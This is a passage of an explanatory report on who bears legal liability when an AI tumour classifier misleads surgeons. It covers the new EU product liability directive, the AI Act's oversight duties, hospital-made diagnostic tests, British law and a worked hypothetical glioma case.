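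Two other provisions could matter for classifiers. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, its failure to do so counts towards a finding of defect. A classifier that warns of acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL) might be such a product. Courts can also treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a software version is identical, so one ruling could affect every hospital that uses that version.

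### Disclosure and presumptions

A patient cannot normally see a developer's training data or test results. Under the directive, a patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the manufacturer to compile new documents for this purpose and present them in an understandable form. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

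The court must also presume certain facts, although the manufacturer can try to disprove them.

| What has happened or what the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use | The product was defective |
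| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The rule in the last row may help patients most. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union give machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of what can make a claim too difficult to prove, and the patient does not have to explain how the AI works.

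How much this helps the patient depends on the country's usual standard of proof. Suppose experts agree that, without the classifier's answer, a surgeon would have continued operating in six out of ten such cases. That would not be enough in a court that requires a high degree of probability, but it might count as "likely" under the directive, which sets no percentage for the term. Where courts already require only that something be more likely than not, the patient would gain little.

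### Updates, retraining and the manufacturer's defences

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they supplied the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software within their control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can send updates counts as having control. The developer of a leukaemia classifier can therefore be liable years after the sale if an update, or continued learning during use, makes the classifier overconfident.

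A hospital becomes the manufacturer of a product it bought if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use. Product safety law may define which changes are substantial. If it does not, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance or purpose in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. A hospital that retrained a classifier on its own slides could meet that test. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 might also meet it, if the manufacturer had not planned for that setting. The hospital would not be liable if it could prove that the harm came from a part it had not changed.

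A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Suppose a classifier names the wrong tumour because its training data did not include the right type. If scientists had already described that type, the developer could hardly claim that the gap was undiscoverable, even if nobody at the company had read their work. The developer could also lose the defence if scientists describe the type after launch, because the product remains under its control for as long as it can send updates.

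If a defect and a pathologist's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. It may then be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. Only carelessness by the patient, or by someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the amount.

### Which countries have changed their laws

All 27 member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and at least four have done so. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act. In late summer, Slovakia and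 the Netherlands had bills in parliament, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

If a country misses the deadline, a patient there cannot normally enforce the directive directly against a private company, but its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A patient may have more success against a public hospital, because EU law sometimes lets people rely on a directive against a state body.

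The national laws also differ. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was impossible to discover, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden propose to help patients who have difficulty proving their case, even if the difficulty is not "excessive". Reed Smith points out that the directive does not expressly allow that change, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

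German courts will be able to order disclosure from people and organisations that are not being sued. A&O Shearman gives suppliers, software providers and regulators as examples. These third parties will be able to withhold trade secrets, and if they disclose nothing, the court will not presume that the product was defective.

### Negligence and the abandoned AI liability directive

A patient who claims that a pathologist ignored the frozen section, or that a hospital used a classifier on unsuitable patients, must rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a careless act, such as ignoring the instructions, had led to the AI's harmful output.

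The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. As a result, EU law helps a patient prove a case against the manufacturer but not a negligence claim against the hospital over the same wrong answer. Some patients may therefore sue the manufacturer even when the hospital is more to blame. National law can make the negligence claim easier to prove. German courts, for example, presume causation when a doctor has made a gross error that could have caused the injury.

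Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to revive liability rules for AI. Arguing for the rules, one Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Centre-right members want less regulation and more investment. Jozef Síkela, a European commissioner, told the Parliament that the Commission had dropped the proposal because governments and members could not agree on it, so a new one could easily fail for the same reason.

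### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies design AI systems and how organisations use them. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or diagnostic test that needs an independent body's approval before sale, as commercial tests that diagnose cancer normally do.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

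- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its answer
- stop it

Article 26 covers organisations that use these systems, including hospitals. A hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the right training, competence, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it chooses the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. For a tumour classifier, that could mean checking that samples contain enough tumour.

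These duties do not yet apply to hospitals that use AI medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before then will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The duties may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the device rules that would also move medical devices and diagnostic tests to a part of the AI Act where Articles 14 and 26 do not apply. The Commission could then add AI design requirements to the device rules instead. The proposal needs approval from the Parliament and the member states.

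If Article 14 comes to apply, it could also affect compensation. A patient might argue that a classifier breaks a mandatory safety rule if it gives clinicians no usable way to reject its answer. If the court agreed that the rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm, it would have to presume that the classifier was defective.

### Oversight when a surgeon has minutes

During brain surgery, the surgeon cannot easily oversee a classifier, because the pathologist relays its result and the surgeon may never see the score. The pathologist can more realistically oversee it, but may have only a few minutes between receiving the result and phoning the operating theatre.

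Nobody can check a neural network's reasoning in that time, but the pathologist can check whether the sample contained enough tumour, whether the result fits the frozen section and the scan, and whether the second-highest-scoring category would lead to a different operation. The laboratory's screen could show the information for these checks beside the score.

Before the operation starts, the surgeon and pathologist could agree which results would change the plan and what to do if the classifier and the frozen section disagree. They might decide that no result from the classifier alone justifies removing tissue next to the brainstem, and that "incurable" is not a reason to stop early unless other evidence supports it. The pathologist would then have a rule to apply under pressure, and the hospital would have a record of what it had asked the pathologist to do.

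Practice at overruling the classifier is harder to arrange because errors are rare. In the largest test on real sequencing runs, about 3% of Sturgeon's confident answers were wrong. At that rate, a hospital with 50 confident answers a year would see one or two errors on average and have about a one-in-five chance of seeing none. Pathologists could learn little from so few cases. Simulated operations with planted errors would give them more practice and show whether they can catch the mistakes at all; if they cannot, their approval adds little protection.

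### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The argument applies easily to a pathologist who has two minutes to approve a classifier's answer. If the answer is wrong, the hospital can say a human made the final decision, and the developer can point to instructions telling doctors to use their own judgement. But the pathologist may have had no evidence that could have revealed the error. A rule requiring a human signature might then make patients less safe if it leads the hospital to use a classifier it would otherwise have considered too risky.

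Defenders of human oversight can reply that courts judge negligence by what a competent doctor could have done with the same time and information, so a pathologist with no reason to doubt the classifier's answer should not be found negligent. Under the new directive, the developer also cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the pathologist. Even when time is short, the human check can catch the most obvious mistakes.

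This reply is convincing about compensation but less so about blame. The pathologist may face an internal investigation, a complaint to the professional regulator and months of worry, even if a court later finds no negligence. The mock-jury experiments also suggest that people judge doctors by how they used the AI as well as by the missed diagnosis. A hospital could share the responsibility more fairly by recording when the result arrived, what else the pathologist could see and how long they had to decide. Investigators could then ask whether the hospital had made proper oversight possible.

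### A hospital's own diagnostic test

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation governs tests on samples taken from the body, including the software that interprets them. Under Article 5(5), a hospital can make and use its own test without an independent body's approval. It has to meet these main conditions:

- **Safety and performance:** the test must meet the regulation's general requirements, and the hospital has to explain publicly any that it does not fully meet.
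- **Quality:** the hospital needs a suitable quality management system, and its laboratory must comply with the international standard ISO 15189 or equivalent national rules.
- **No transfer:** the hospital cannot pass the test to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- **Openness:** it must publish a declaration about the test and give regulators further information if they ask.
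- **Review:** it has to learn from clinical use and correct problems.
- **Need:** from 31 December 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent test on the market meets its patients' needs equally well.

The last condition could force a hospital to reconsider a test that works well. If a company sells an approved tumour classifier in 2031, a hospital that made its own will have to show that its patients need something different, such as a faster result or better coverage of childhood tumours. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would relax some of the conditions for hospital-made tests.

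A hospital that makes its own test without independent approval can still be liable for it. The product liability directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes a product, including for their own use. The directive applies only if the hospital puts the test into service "in the course of a commercial activity", but this covers products made for a publicly funded service.

The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar result under the 1985 law. In the Veedfald case, a donated kidney became unusable after a Danish hospital flushed it with a defective fluid made by another hospital under the same public owner. In 2001, the court rejected the argument that the owner was exempt because it had not sold the fluid and the treatment was publicly funded. The same reasoning should apply to a tumour classifier that a hospital makes and uses itself.

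The AI Act may treat a hospital-made test more leniently. Its definition of a high-risk medical product depends on whether the product needs independent approval, so a hospital-made test would seem to fall outside it. The hospital would then avoid the specific duties in Articles 14 and 26, but it would carry more of the liability.

### Britain

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which came from the EU's older product liability law. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, but it is uncertain whether software on its own is a product. Northern Ireland, however, must adopt the new directive under the Windsor Framework, a 2023 agreement between the UK and the EU. Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress towards doing so as of September 2026.

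The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 that British product law should cover software and AI. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027. A final report should follow in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The government would then decide whether to legislate, so a patient injured in the next year or two will probably have to rely on the current law.

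The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. In September 2025, it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. From December 2025 to February 2026, the commission asked for evidence on subjects including how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians. It was due to make recommendations in 2026, but these would not themselves change who has to pay compensation.

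British device law is looser than the EU's for diagnostic tests that a hospital makes and uses on its own premises. It largely exempts them, though the MHRA has proposed adding conditions. NHS organisations must assess and record the clinical risks of health software before they introduce it. Jia and colleagues' safety case for the prostate tool is an example of such work.

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, applies its ordinary professional standards to the use of AI. Doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make with it and should work within their competence, so a pathologist cannot answer a complaint just by saying that the classifier gave the diagnosis. But the standards do not specify how much checking is enough when a surgeon is waiting.

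Under English negligence law, a doctor is not usually negligent if a responsible group of doctors would have done the same and their view is logical. For a new classifier, however, there may not yet be an accepted practice to compare the doctor's conduct with. An NHS patient would normally claim against the trust that employs the doctor, so the doctor would rarely pay compensation personally, but the General Medical Council could still investigate.

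### One wrong tumour classification

Suppose a surgeon operates on a woman's brain tumour in a German public hospital in 2029. A commercial classifier that went on sale that year identifies the tumour as an H3-mutant diffuse midline glioma, with a score of 0.96. The frozen section shows only that it is an aggressive glioma. The pathologist passes on the classifier's result, and the surgeon, believing the tumour incurable, ends the operation early. Two weeks later, a genetic test finds no H3 mutation. The patient needs a second operation, which leaves her with a weak arm.

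Her claim against the company does not depend on whether its staff were careless. Her lawyers could ask the court to order the company to disclose how often the classifier confuses these two tumours and what scores it gives when it does. The hospital might have to provide its logs and the details of the sample. If the classifier often makes this mistake at high scores, she has good evidence of a defect. If it was an isolated error within a reasonable error rate, she may well lose.

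She also has to show that the defect caused her injury. The company could argue that the surgeon would have stopped anyway because the tumour was close to vital structures. A plan written before the result arrived could help either side, depending on what it said. If the complexity of the case made proof excessively difficult, she would need to show only that the defect was a likely cause.

Her separate claim against the hospital would be for negligence. She might argue that a competent pathologist would have warned the surgeon that the frozen section could not confirm the mutation. If Article 26 applied by then, she could also point to any failure to train the pathologist or give them authority to reject the answer, which would support her claim but not guarantee compensation.

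If the hospital had built the classifier itself from free software and first used it in 2029, the hospital would be the manufacturer, and the patient could claim against it for both a defective product and negligence. She could sue the hospital without first working out whether the software or the pathologist was mainly to blame, though she would still have to prove at least one of the claims. The developers of the free software would not be liable under the directive if they had supplied it outside a commercial activity.

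Refusing to hand over its logs would also have more serious legal consequences for the hospital. In the first version, the court could penalise the hospital for refusing but could not presume that the company's classifier was defective. In the second, the refusal would create that presumption because the hospital is the defendant. The court could also presume a defect if the hospital had never properly tested the classifier on gliomas, because the diagnostic regulation requires evidence of performance. The hospital could try to disprove the presumption, but would have no outside manufacturer to share the cost.

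If the same operation took place in England under today's law, she would probably rely on negligence in both versions. To bring a product liability claim, she would first have to show that software counts as a product, which is in doubt.
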